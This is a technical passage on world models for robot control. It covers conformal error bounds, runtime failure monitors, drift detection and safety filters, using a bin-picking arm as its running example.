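*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. It covers agents that act partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would achieve at least half the best possible success rate and reveal nothing. The paper also covers agents that can't see the whole state, but only if the goals refer to the real state of the world. If the goals refer to what the agent observes, it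 can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A robot policy that learns to match a goal image could therefore succeed without containing a recoverable model of an object's weight or grip.

Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents must learn a world model, which weakens one argument for direct policies. But their theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in such a model, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show the agent uses that information to plan. The theorem also has little bearing on the bin-picking arm, whose direct policy performs only one task. That policy may contain no usable model of grasping, and adding a separate one may or may not help.

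### What nobody can compute for a camera-based model

To apply the simulation lemma to the arm, the engineers would need $\varepsilon$, the distance between the model's distribution of next states and the real one. They can't calculate it because the real distribution is unknown, so they can only try to find an upper limit. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this problem arises even for models that don't use images.

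Images make this much harder. The same camera image almost never occurs twice, so each situation provides one example of what followed instead of a distribution. If the model predicts a single image, slight differences in brightness will put its total variation distance from reality at or near 1, even when the jar is in the right place. The bound then allows a 100-point difference in success rate, even though the model might be excellent.

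Wasserstein distance between images isn't much better, because a change in lighting can alter more pixels than a dropped jar. A latent-state model partly avoids this problem by comparing learned features, but nobody knows the real world's Lipschitz constant in those features.

The engineers could instead compare a simple fact, such as whether the gripper is holding an object after each step. The share of steps on which the model's prediction and the recording disagree is an upper limit on the average total variation distance for that fact. If 1,500 independent comparisons contained no disagreement, the engineers could be 95% confident that the disagreement rate was below 0.2%. But steps from the same pick aren't independent, and the comparisons would cover only the movements in the recordings. The engineers also couldn't multiply the result by 50 to get a bound for a whole pick, because the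 comparison leaves out how firmly the gripper holds a jar, which affects what happens next.

Practitioners can still measure the error at the end of a rollout directly on held-out real episodes. They can then use conformal prediction to turn those measurements into a bound without needing $\varepsilon$ or $L$.

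## Calibrating an error bound from data

To calibrate a bound with conformal prediction, the engineers need nothing more than real episodes held out from the world model's training. But the guarantee is weaker than its percentage suggests, and the bound can become invalid when a planner controls the arm.

### From 99 episodes to a bound

Suppose the engineers want to know how far the model may misplace an object over the five steps that the planner looks ahead, and they want to be right 95% of the time. They proceed as follows:

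1. They choose an error score, a single number that is larger for worse predictions. Here it is the distance between the object's predicted and real positions after five steps.
2. They compute the score once for each of 99 held-out episodes, starting from a random moment in each.
3. They sort the 99 scores and use the 95th smallest, say 6 mm, as the bound.

The justification is a matter of counting. If the next episode is like the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 scores. In 95 of those places, it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the original 99. For $n$ episodes and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the rank to use is

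$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If $k$ is larger than $n$, no finite bound exists. A 95% bound therefore takes at least 19 episodes, a 99% bound 99, and a 99.9% bound 999. A poor model also gets a valid bound, but a wide one.

The counting works only if the episodes are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Picks from the same bin resemble each other, so the engineers should draw the 99 episodes from many different bins.

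The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates, explains that the bound from any one set has a coverage somewhat above or below the target. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) gives the distribution of this coverage, which is $\text{Beta}(k,\, n+1-k)$ when the scores are independent and continuous. For a 95% target, it works out as follows:

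| Calibration episodes | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.8 points | 14% |
| 99 | 2.2 points | 2.5% |
| 999 | 0.7 points | Almost zero |

With 99 episodes, there is about a 45% chance that the actual coverage is below 95%. The engineers can lower that chance to 4% by using the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th, which widens the bound. They can also use the distribution of the actual coverage to decide how many episodes to record, as *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) suggests for new applications.

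*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that testing the bound on more episodes adds another source of variation. If the engineers check their bound on 100 new episodes, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a result of 91% would not show that anything was wrong.

### Covering every step of a plan

To avoid collisions, the planner needs a bound that holds at all five steps, not just the last. The engineers could calibrate a separate bound for each step and allow a 1% miss rate at each, so that the chance of any miss is at most 5%. With 99 episodes, each bound would be the largest error recorded at that step, so a single bad recording could set it. Keeping the same 5% limit over a whole 50-step pick would require a 0.1% miss rate at each step and at least 999 episodes.

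The alternative is to score each episode by its largest error over all the steps and calibrate that one number. Ninety-nine episodes are then enough for a plan of any length. But errors usually grow over a rollout, so a bound wide enough for the last step is needlessly wide for the first. Weights can correct this. If $e_t$ is the error at step $t$ and $w_t$ is its weight, the score is

$$s = \max_t\; w_t\, e_t$$

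and the bound at step $t$ is the calibrated score divided by $w_t$. Suppose the typical error grows from 1 mm to 5 mm over the five steps, and each weight is 1 divided by the typical error. If the calibrated score is 1.4, the bound grows from 1.4 mm to 7 mm. The weights have to come from separate recordings, because otherwise they would fit the calibration episodes better than the next one.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, tried both approaches with 1,000 calibration runs, using 100 of them to choose the weights. The results were nearly the same in most of the simulated systems, but separate bounds did better for one drone. That drone's errors were about the same size at every step, so there was little for the weights to correct.

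### What an average hides

Suppose glass jars make up 10% of picks, and the bound covers only 60% of them. If it covers 99% of the other picks, the overall coverage is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 99%, or about 95%. The guarantee holds, even though the model misplaces 40% of the jars by more than the bound.

The engineers can calibrate glass separately, but they would have to record more episodes with glass jars, because a 95% bound needs at least 19 jars and their 99 episodes contain only about ten. In *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Chandra, Navneet and colleagues (2026) group the regions of a city by their past forecasting errors and calibrate each group separately. They also divide each error by the uncertainty that the model reported for that forecast. The bound is then wider where the reported uncertainty is high,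 which helps only if the errors tend to be larger there too.

Grouping guarantees coverage only for the groups that someone defined. If the model is also bad at wet jars, the bound for glass still holds only on average over wet and dry ones. Conformal prediction can't guarantee 95% coverage for every individual situation without further assumptions.

### When the planner changes the picks

The 99 recordings come from the direct policy. A planner favours movements that the model overrates, so the errors on the plans it chooses will tend to be larger than those in the recordings, and the ranking argument no longer applies.

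The most reliable repair is to recalibrate on the planner's own actions. The engineers let the planner make 99 picks under supervision and calibrate on the errors of the plans it carried out, which include the effect of choosing overrated movements. But if the planner uses the bound as a safety margin, a new bound changes its choices. The engineers can handle this by starting with a generous margin, such as 10 mm. If the picks made with that margin give a bound of 8 mm, they keep the 10 mm margin, but if the bound is 12 mm, they widen the margin and repeat the test. They need new picks after any later change to the planner, the model or the mix of objects.

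Another repair, weighted conformal prediction, reuses the old recordings but gives more weight to those that resemble what the planner does. Suppose the direct policy approaches objects steeply in 5% of picks and the planner does so in 50%. Each steep recording then gets a weight of 10, and every other recording gets about 0.5. Only about five of the 99 recordings are steep approaches, and these carry half the weight. A new steep pick gets no finite bound, because the pick itself has about 9% of the total weight and its unknown error could be the largest. A finite bound would require about 190 recordings.

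Reweighting assumes that the direct policy sometimes made every kind of movement that the planner makes, and that the engineers know how much more often the planner makes each kind. It also assumes that the same movement in the same situation has the same result whether the policy or the planner chose it. If the engineers weight only by angle, they will not account for the planner's tendency to choose, among steep grasps, the ones that the model overrates.

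### Adjusting the bound during operation

Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for conditions that keep changing. It adjusts the bound after every prediction. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ the rate used to set the bound for pick $t$, and $m_t$ equal to 1 if the real error exceeded that bound and 0 if it did not. Then

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

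where $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustments. With a target of 5% and a $\gamma$ of 0.01, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095, which widens the bound, and a success raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels 19 successes. (Chandra and colleagues give the correct formula in their main text, but an appendix has the sign reversed, so that a miss would narrow the bound.)

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the adjustments over $T$ picks:

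$$\text{average miss rate} - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma\,T}$$

Once $\alpha_t$ reaches zero, the method makes the bound infinite, so no more misses can occur until $\alpha_t$ rises above zero again. This keeps $\alpha_t$ from falling below $-\gamma$. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 5%, the miss rate over 1,000 picks is at most 5.6%, whatever the planner does and however the objects change.

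This guarantee applies to the average over many picks, not to the next one. The 50 or so misses could all happen within one hour, or all involve glass. A useless bound that is unlimited for 95% of picks and zero for the rest could also satisfy the guarantee. The arm also has to observe the real outcome of each pick, and it gets data only on the movements it carries out.

### Keeping a margin from obstacles

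A planner can use the bound to avoid collisions. Let $\hat p$ be the predicted position of the gripper, $p$ its real position and $o$ the position of an obstacle. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|p - o\| \;\ge\; \|\hat p - o\| - \|p - \hat p\|$$

If the prediction error is at most $q$, a gripper whose predicted path stays more than $q$ from the obstacle will not touch it. If the obstacle can move and the model may also misplace it by up to $q$, the margin must be $2q$. The engineers can avoid doubling the margin by calibrating the error in the predicted distance between the gripper and the obstacle. Only overestimates of this distance are dangerous, so the score can ignore underestimates, which often makes the bound tighter.

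Margins rule out some good picks. With a 6 mm margin on each side, a finger 8 mm wide can enter only gaps of at least 20 mm, even if the typical error is 2 mm. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% would widen the margin and rule out more picks. When no plan leaves enough room, the arm needs another option, such as handing over to a fallback controller.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, built such margins into a shield, which is software that checks a policy's actions before a robot carries them out. Their simulated robots drive, press buttons and push objects near obstacles, while gravity, friction and other physical properties change from episode to episode. The world model isn't told the new values. It predicts with a weighted sum of learned functions and refits the weights to the robot's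 recent movements. The shield then works as follows:

1. If the robot is far from every obstacle, the policy acts freely.
2. Otherwise, the policy proposes several actions and the world model predicts the result of each.
3. The shield rejects any action whose predicted distance from an obstacle is less than the required distance plus $2q$, where an adaptive conformal method sets $q$.
4. It picks at random among the best remaining actions. If none remain, it takes the proposal that keeps the greatest predicted distance.

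Let $\delta$ be the permitted miss rate and $\bar\epsilon$ the long-run share of steps at which no action passes the check. Kwon and colleagues prove that the share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

The paper sets $\delta$ to 2%. If a safe action always exists, at most 2% of steps are unsafe. If 10% of steps have no safe action, the limit is nearly 12%. The theorem doesn't determine how large $\bar\epsilon$ will be.

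The proof assumes that the bound holds with 98% probability at each step, which the adaptive method doesn't guarantee. This gap matters little here because a step can be unsafe only if the prediction missed or no safe action existed, so a long-run miss rate of $\delta$ is enough to limit the rate of unsafe steps to $\delta + \bar\epsilon$. But the robot takes the first 100 steps of each episode without the bound, because those steps are used to calibrate the method.

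A more serious problem is that a 2% guarantee is weak for these robots. Across eight tasks in training, an ordinary policy without a shield was unsafe in only 1.7% of steps on average, though it had the advantage of being told the physical values. The full system, which also penalises risky actions during training, averaged between 1.6% and 1.7%, depending on how many actions the policy proposed. It was safer than the ordinary policy on seven of the eight tasks with 50 proposals, but on only two with 20.

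Kwon and colleagues trained another policy with the penalty alone, which is the closest thing to a matched baseline. Adding the shield to this policy lowered its rate of unsafe steps on between two and five of the eight tasks. Each result is an average of only three training runs, so small effects in either direction could be chance. They also report a good balance of safety and reward under physical conditions outside the training range, where adaptation should matter more. The full system took 5% to 45% longer per episode than the ordinary policy.

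### Certifying a policy before it runs

Ma and colleagues use conformal bounds to check a policy in advance. Their method, conformal reachability, starts from one initial state and uses the world model to predict the states the policy will lead to. It draws a region as large as the calibrated error around each predicted state. If none of these regions touches an unsafe state, the initial state passes the check.

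One of their systems is a cart that balances a pole, which must stay within 0.2 radians of vertical. If the model predicts an angle of 0.15 and the bound is 0.03, the largest possible angle is 0.18 and the step passes. With a bound of 0.06, the angle could reach 0.21 and the step fails.

The method repeats this check for $N$ random starting states. If $V$ of them pass, the probability that a whole run is safe is at least

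$$\left(\frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

The square root accounts for checking only a sample of starting states, $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate for a whole run, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the sample was misleading. Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a $\delta$ of 0.05. Even if every state passes, the result is 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%, which still allows more than one run in six to be unsafe. A stronger certificate would need a smaller $\alpha$, which widens the regions and makes it harder for each state to pass.

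Their training method, ReCORS, rewards the policy both for doing the task and for passing this check. They tested it in seven simulated settings, including lane following, drones and a running robot. On the cart, ReCORS gave a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the five comparison methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Two of those methods matched it on some drone tasks, but only because their drones had learned to stay in place. In several settings, other methods earned more reward but had much weaker safety.

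The theorem assumes that the bound has 90% coverage from every starting state, but conformal prediction provides 90% on average over starting states. Average coverage is enough for a slightly different argument. A run is safe if its starting state passes and the bound holds, so the probability of safety is at least the share of states that pass minus $\alpha$. When 97% pass, this gives 87%, almost the same as 0.97 × 0.9. When half pass, it gives 40% instead of 45%.

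For the bin, the harder assumption to meet is that the policy can observe the complete state. Ma and colleagues call this the main open problem. A camera above the bin can't show jars buried under others, so the same grasp may have different results in two bins that look the same.

### A proof that relies on the model's own sensitivity

Chandra and colleagues claim a safety guarantee for a controller of traffic lights at 16 simulated intersections. The guarantee uses a Lyapunov function, a score that is low when traffic flows freely. If the score falls on average whenever queues or waiting times exceed their limits, traffic will tend to return to acceptable conditions. The controller uses a world model to choose actions that should lower the score, so the proof must show that the real score also falls.

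It does this by limiting the effect of the model's errors. Chandra and colleagues measured an average error of 0.074, as a fraction of the size of the next state. To convert this fraction into an absolute error, they need to know how large the next state can be. That depends on the Jacobian of the real traffic system, which describes how strongly the next state responds to small changes in the current one. They don't know it, so they substitute the Jacobian of the world model. The largest tolerable error is then

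$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{c}{\bar L\,(1 + \bar J)} = 0.089$$

Here $\bar L = 2.41$ limits how fast the Lyapunov score can change, $\bar J = 1.23$ limits the size of the model's Jacobian, and $c$ combines the controller's settings with the average violation of the limits. Since 0.074 is less than 0.089, Chandra and colleagues conclude that the conditions of their theorem hold.

Working backwards gives a $c$ of about 0.48. If the real system's Jacobian had a size above about 1.68 instead of 1.23, the tolerable error would fall below 0.074 and the check would fail. Real traffic could easily be more sensitive than the model, because on a nearly full road a few extra cars can turn a short queue into one that blocks the previous junction. Chandra and colleagues also limit the model's sensitivity during training, which makes the check easier to pass for a given measured error but doesn't make the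 real traffic less sensitive.

The proof also treats the average error as if it applied at every step, although errors may be largest in heavy congestion, when safety matters most. The formula in the appendix divides by the average size of the state, but the main theorem omits this division. The omission is harmless if the states are scaled to a size of about 1, but the check would fail at sizes above 1.2.

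In simulation, the controller completed 95.2% of episodes without a violation, compared with 86% for the best alternative. When Chandra and colleagues removed the Lyapunov constraint, the rate fell to 71.4%. So the constraint appears to work, but the guarantee remains unproven. They could test the doubtful assumption directly in a simulator by adding a few cars to a queue and measuring how much the next state changes.

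### Why a latent bound may not limit physical error

For a latent-state model, the easiest score to calibrate is the distance between the predicted and observed features. Conformal prediction will give a valid bound on this distance, but that bound may not limit the error in the jar's predicted position. At the extreme, if an encoder turns every image into the same list of features, every prediction is exactly right and the bound is zero, even if the jar is on the floor.

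Real encoders keep more information, but they still discard some of it. If an encoder ignores the transparent rim of a jar, two positions a centimetre apart can have almost the same features. To convert a latent bound into millimetres, the engineers would have to show that any two states with similar features are also physically close. Formally, they need a constant $c > 0$ such that

$$\|E(x) - E(x')\| \;\ge\; c\,\|x - x'\|$$

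for all physical states $x$ and $x'$ that could occur, where $E$ gives the features of a state. A latent error of at most $q$ would then mean a physical error of at most $q/c$, provided that the predicted features correspond to a possible state. A Lipschitz limit on the encoder doesn't help, because it works in the opposite direction and guarantees only that physically close states have similar features.

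The engineers can avoid the problem by calibrating physical error from the start. They train a small network to read the object's position from the predicted features, then compare its output with the position measured by a separate sensor, such as a depth camera. The resulting bound covers the combined error of the world model and the small network. The engineers need measured positions only for the episodes used to train the small network or calibrate the bound, but those episodes must include the objects that are hardest to measure, such as glass jars.

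## Monitoring the model in operation and falling back when it fails

A calibrated bound holds for picks like those in the calibration set. The model's errors can exceed that bound if a lamp on the line ages, a supplier changes its packaging or someone knocks the camera. The engineers therefore need a runtime monitor that detects the problem early enough, and a safe action for the arm to take when the alarm sounds.

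### Signals a monitor can use

The simplest sign that the model is failing is a mismatch between its prediction and what the camera shows next. Checking for this needs no labels or second model, and conformal prediction sets the threshold for how large a mismatch counts as a failure. If the model predicts that the gripper will be 80 mm above a jar and it ends up 95 mm above, the arm can still stop. But a mismatch appears only after the arm has moved, so if the model wrongly predicts that the jar will stay in the gripper, the jar may already be on the floor when the error is detected.

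To get a warning before the arm moves, the engineers could train five models from different random starting points and raise an alarm when their predictions diverge. However, all five may share the same error, as can happen with the ensembles used for uncertainty penalties.

Running several large video models at once also takes a lot of computation. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead adds to one video model a small network that estimates the probability that each small patch of the predicted video is accurate. On held-out robot recordings, these probabilities matched the observed frequencies well, but they were a weak guide to where the errors were. The correlation between confidence and error was −0.37 for one version and −0.17 for a more flexible one. Calibration alone doesn't identify errors, because a model that gets 90% of patches right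 and reports 90% for every patch is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which patches are wrong.

Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 real robot movements with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or grippers, and report that the estimates still picked out faulty regions. Their theoretical guarantee covers only the training distribution, and the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes this limit as general to such methods. An earlier method, in *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025), gives only one estimate per video but separates uncertainty from lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to inherent randomness. This is useful because more recordings can reduce only the first kind.

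A monitor can also check how much an image or planned movement differs from the training data. This may catch problems nobody anticipated, but it can also flag harmless changes, such as a new label on a tin, and miss dangerous ones, such as a jar that looks ordinary but may slip because it is turned slightly the wrong way.

A failure predictor learns directly from labelled attempts which situations lead to failure. Someone has to collect and label failures first, and the predictor may miss a kind of failure that the examples don't include.

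### A check half a second before the gripper closes

Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026), in *ContactGuard*, combine a world model with a learned failure predictor. Their monitor works alongside a direct policy that plans a short sequence of movements at a time:

1. The monitor waits until the planned sequence will close the gripper within the next half second.
2. A latent-state world model predicts the features of the scene half a second after the gripper closes.
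3. A simple classifier turns those features into a failure score.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the robot stops before closing the gripper.

The world model was trained on unlabelled recordings, and the classifier on about 250 labelled attempts per task. Each check takes 22 milliseconds, less than the 33 milliseconds between control steps.

The team tested the monitor on a real two-armed robot, with 50 live attempts at each of four tasks. When the monitor flagged an attempt, the robot paused for five seconds with the gripper open and then continued, so the team could see whether the grasp would have failed. The trial therefore measured the accuracy of the alarms without preventing any failures.

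The table compares ContactGuard with a classifier that uses the current features and the planned movements but doesn't predict what will follow. The classifier is nearly a matched baseline, since both use the same image encoder and labelled attempts.

| Object | ContactGuard: failures caught | ContactGuard: false alarms | No prediction: failures caught | No prediction: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
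| Cup | 22 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Box | 22 of 22 | 7 of 28 | 21 of 22 | 11 of 28 |
| Pencil | 19 of 22 | 3 of 28 | 15 of 22 | 4 of 28 |
| Towel | 19 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| All | 82 of 94 | 13 of 106 | 66 of 94 | 20 of 106 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the 16 extra failures caught, but some of the difference may come from the choice of thresholds. The probability that a random failure gets a higher score than a random success is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on a threshold. Guessing would give 0.5, and ContactGuard achieved between 0.90 and 0.97. The classifier without prediction was within 0.01 of ContactGuard on boxes and towels, but 0.09 lower on cups and 0.10 lower on pencils.

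Zheng and colleagues also tested two detectors that were trained only on successes and flag anything unfamiliar. The detectors did fairly well on cups, scoring 0.84 and 0.88. On boxes they scored 0.28 and 0.33, which is worse than guessing, because they rated successful box grasps as more unfamiliar than failed ones.

To check that the monitor responds to the planned movement, the team replaced the movements in successful attempts with those from failed attempts, leaving the images unchanged. The failure score rose in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the task.

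The score is not a probability of failure, and its threshold was 0.022 for boxes and 0.613 for towels, so the bin-picking engineers would need to set one for each kind of object. They would also need a separate world model for the monitor. ContactGuard checks a policy that doesn't plan with a world model, but the bin-picking planner does use one and has already rejected the grasps that its model predicts will fail. A monitor that used the same model would approve nearly all the rest, including those whose chances of success the model overestimates.

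### Warnings further ahead

Test pilots fly risky manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) designed a monitor that signals when the pilot should abort (*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*). It uses the last three measurements to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead, then checks whether the prediction is closer to past unsafe states or to safe ones. They calibrated the alarm on 50 simulated flights that became unsafe, with sideways acceleration of at least 0.5 g.

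In tests on 500 simulated flights, the share of unsafe flights without a timely warning stayed within the chosen limit. The monitor did better than three alternatives, including one that used the current acceleration and one that skipped prediction, but not better than a simpler method that predicted the acceleration and compared it with the known safety limit. Engineers may not need a learned classifier when they can write down the safety limit, as with the distance between a gripper and a wall.

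The guarantee limits missed warnings but not false alarms, and it depends on the real aircraft resembling the simulated ones. With 50 unsafe examples, it can't limit the miss rate to less than about 2%. A warning of 0.25 seconds is also very short for a person, who needs about that long just to react to a simple signal. The simulation didn't test whether a pilot could recover in time.

Predicting further ahead gives people more time to respond but makes the warnings less reliable. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, used camera images to predict whether a system would be safe at a later moment. They tested their methods on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and small physical cars. For the racing car, their most accurate design used a world model to predict the future and a classifier to label it safe or unsafe. It misclassified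 18% of unsafe situations as safe when predicting 60 frames ahead, and 36% at 180 frames. On the physical cars, the world-model designs were no more accurate overall than a network that predicted safety directly from the images.

The classifier can also fail because predicted images look different from real ones. It labeled only 0.4% of unsafe racing-car scenes as safe when given real images, but 53% when given a set of badly distorted predictions. Mao and colleagues reduced the 53% to 7% by adjusting the classifier during operation until it gave consistent answers for several altered copies of the same image. ContactGuard avoids much of the problem because its classifier is trained on predicted features.

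Mao and colleagues also used conformal prediction to bound the error in the predicted chance of safety. In a test at a short horizon, the bounds held in 96% to 99% of cases. The average bound for the racing car was about 9 percentage points. With that bound, if a group of situations has an average predicted safety of 85%, about 76% to 94% of them should actually be safe. The bound gives little information about any single situation in the group. Labelling took a manageable amount of work. For the physical cars, people spent 5 to 10 hours labelling more than 10,000 images.

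A bound can also become useless when very different outcomes are possible. If a grasp will either lift a jar by 200 mm or leave it where it is, an interval from 0 to 200 mm is valid but uninformative. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) generates many possible futures, sorts them by type and calibrates an interval for each type. This gave much narrower intervals in navigation and driving tests.

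Safety rules may change too. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates a fixed set of conditions from images, such as whether a distance has stayed above a limit for the last few seconds. Engineers can combine these conditions into new rules without retraining or recalibrating the monitor, and the monitor's coverage held on recorded Waymo drives. But the rules describe only past and present events, so the monitor still needs a predictor to warn in advance.

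### What false alarms cost

A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate that makes 10 checks a second would produce six false alarms a minute, or 2,880 in an eight-hour shift. To average one per shift, it could be wrong in only one of 288,000 checks. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but add a fifth of a second's delay. The reduction would be smaller than if the checks were independent, because consecutive images are nearly the same and tend to trigger the same mistake. Checking once per grasp, as ContactGuard does, avoids most of this problem.

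The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how often picks fail. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures and flags 10% of good picks:

| Picks that would fail | Failures caught per 1,000 picks | False alarms per 1,000 picks | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

As the arm improves and fails less often, a larger share of the monitor's alarms will be false, even if the monitor hasn't changed. About 86% of ContactGuard's alarms were right when 47% of attempts failed. If 5% of attempts failed, with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, only about 27% of alarms would be right.

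False alarms may still be acceptable. If $p$ is the share of alarms that are right, stopping is worthwhile on average when

$$p \times \text{cost of a failure} > \text{cost of a stop}$$

When $p$ is 30%, stopping is worthwhile only if a failure costs more than about 3.3 times as much as a stop. A broken glass jar that halts the line easily costs that much, but a dropped tin that the arm can pick up again may not. The engineers could therefore use a lower alarm threshold for glass.

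### Detecting slow drift

A camera that slips by a fraction of a millimetre each day may never cause one large prediction error. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, can detect the change by adding up small ones. Let $x_t$ be the error on pick $t$, measured in standard deviations above its normal average. The test keeps a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

It raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. With $k$ at 0.5, an ordinary pick lowers the total by half a point on average, so the total stays near zero. If the average error rises by one standard deviation, the total grows by about half a point per pick.

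A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. For independent, normally distributed errors, the approximate averages are:

| Threshold $h$ | Picks between false alarms | Picks to detect a rise of 1 standard deviation | Picks to detect a rise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6 | 17 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 | 38 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16 | 84 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 makes false alarms about 20 times rarer and delays detection of the larger rise by only six picks. A test applied to each pick separately, with a false alarm every 940 picks, would take about 52 picks to detect that rise.

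The engineers would need to set the threshold from real data, because errors on picks from the same bin tend to be similar, which produces more false alarms than the table suggests. They should also compare each error with the normal average for that kind of object. Otherwise, a delivery with many glass jars would look like a faulty camera.

Adaptive conformal methods respond to drift by widening the error bound, which can hide the drift. The miss rate may stay at 5% while the bound grows from 6 mm to 15 mm, so the engineers should monitor the bound's width as well.

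These methods usually react equally to harmless and serious misses. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) makes the adjustment larger when a miss coincides with a safety violation. With a 5% target miss rate and a severity setting of 4, it would take 99 successes to undo the adjustment after the worst kind of violation, compared with 19 in the standard method. The paper reports fewer and less severe violations than the standard method. But the extra caution begins only after the first violation, so it cannot prevent that one.

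### Filters that veto actions

A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it looks dangerous. The shield described earlier did this with a margin around obstacles. For hazards that are harder to describe as distances, such as a toppling stack, a filter can learn a safety value from a world model. In simplified form, the value of a state $z$ is

$$V(z) = \min\{\,\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\,\}$$

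Here $\ell(z)$ is positive if the state is safe and negative if it is a failure, and $z'$ is the predicted next state after action $a$. The value is the smallest safety margin along the best available path. If it is negative, the model predicts that no action can prevent a failure. The filter allows an action if the predicted next state has a value above a small threshold, and otherwise switches to a fallback policy that chooses the action with the highest value.

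*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how a world model's errors can mislead a safety filter. The training data for a simulated car never showed it entering a certain forbidden area. For a path into that area, the world model predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

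Their system, UNISafe, trains several small networks to predict the next latent state. It treats a state as a failure if the networks disagree by more than a threshold, using a measure of disagreement meant to exclude ordinary randomness. In the formula, $\ell(z)$ becomes

$$\min\{\,\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\,\}$$

where $u$ is the disagreement, $\epsilon$ is the threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The fallback policy therefore learns to stay away from both known failures and situations that the model doesn't understand.

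In another test with the simulated car, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states. When the team replaced disagreement with a check on whether the predicted state looked familiar, it recognised only 56%, because a model's false predictions tend to look familiar. Checking whether the current state and action were familiar together raised this to 87%. Setting the original filter's threshold 0.3 higher reduced its detection rate from 95% to 43%.

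They also tested filters on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack without dropping the top one. Each result covers 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| World model without uncertainty | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting randomness as uncertainty | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

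UNISafe halved the failure rate compared with no filter, but one attempt in five still failed. Counting randomness as uncertainty prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished. In a Jenga test with a real robot arm, the team replayed 50 movement sequences that had toppled the tower, and UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter that did not account for uncertainty.

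Seo and colleagues calibrated the threshold on ordinary data, so the conformal guarantee limits how often UNISafe flags ordinary situations. It doesn't guarantee that UNISafe will detect unfamiliar ones. The flight-test monitor was calibrated on unsafe flights, so its guarantee limits how often it misses them. An engineer who sees "95% conformal guarantee" on a monitor should check whether it limits false alarms or missed detections.

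UNISafe also depends on its world model. The extra networks learn from the same recordings and latent states, and the fallback policy trains entirely inside the model. If the image encoder doesn't distinguish a glass jar from a plastic one, the networks' predictions may all agree, and the fallback policy may squeeze the jar too hard.

### Choosing a response

The right response depends on what caused the alarm:

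- Planning fewer steps ahead helps if only the later predictions are poor.
- Replanning from a new image helps if an object has moved. If the model itself is wrong, the planner may choose the same bad grasp again, so the software should exclude the grasp that triggered the alarm.
- Switching to a fallback controller helps if the planner's model is wrong but the rest of the system works. For the bin, this could be the old direct policy.
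- Stopping is usually safe before the gripper touches anything, although it holds up the line. It is not an option for an aircraft in flight.
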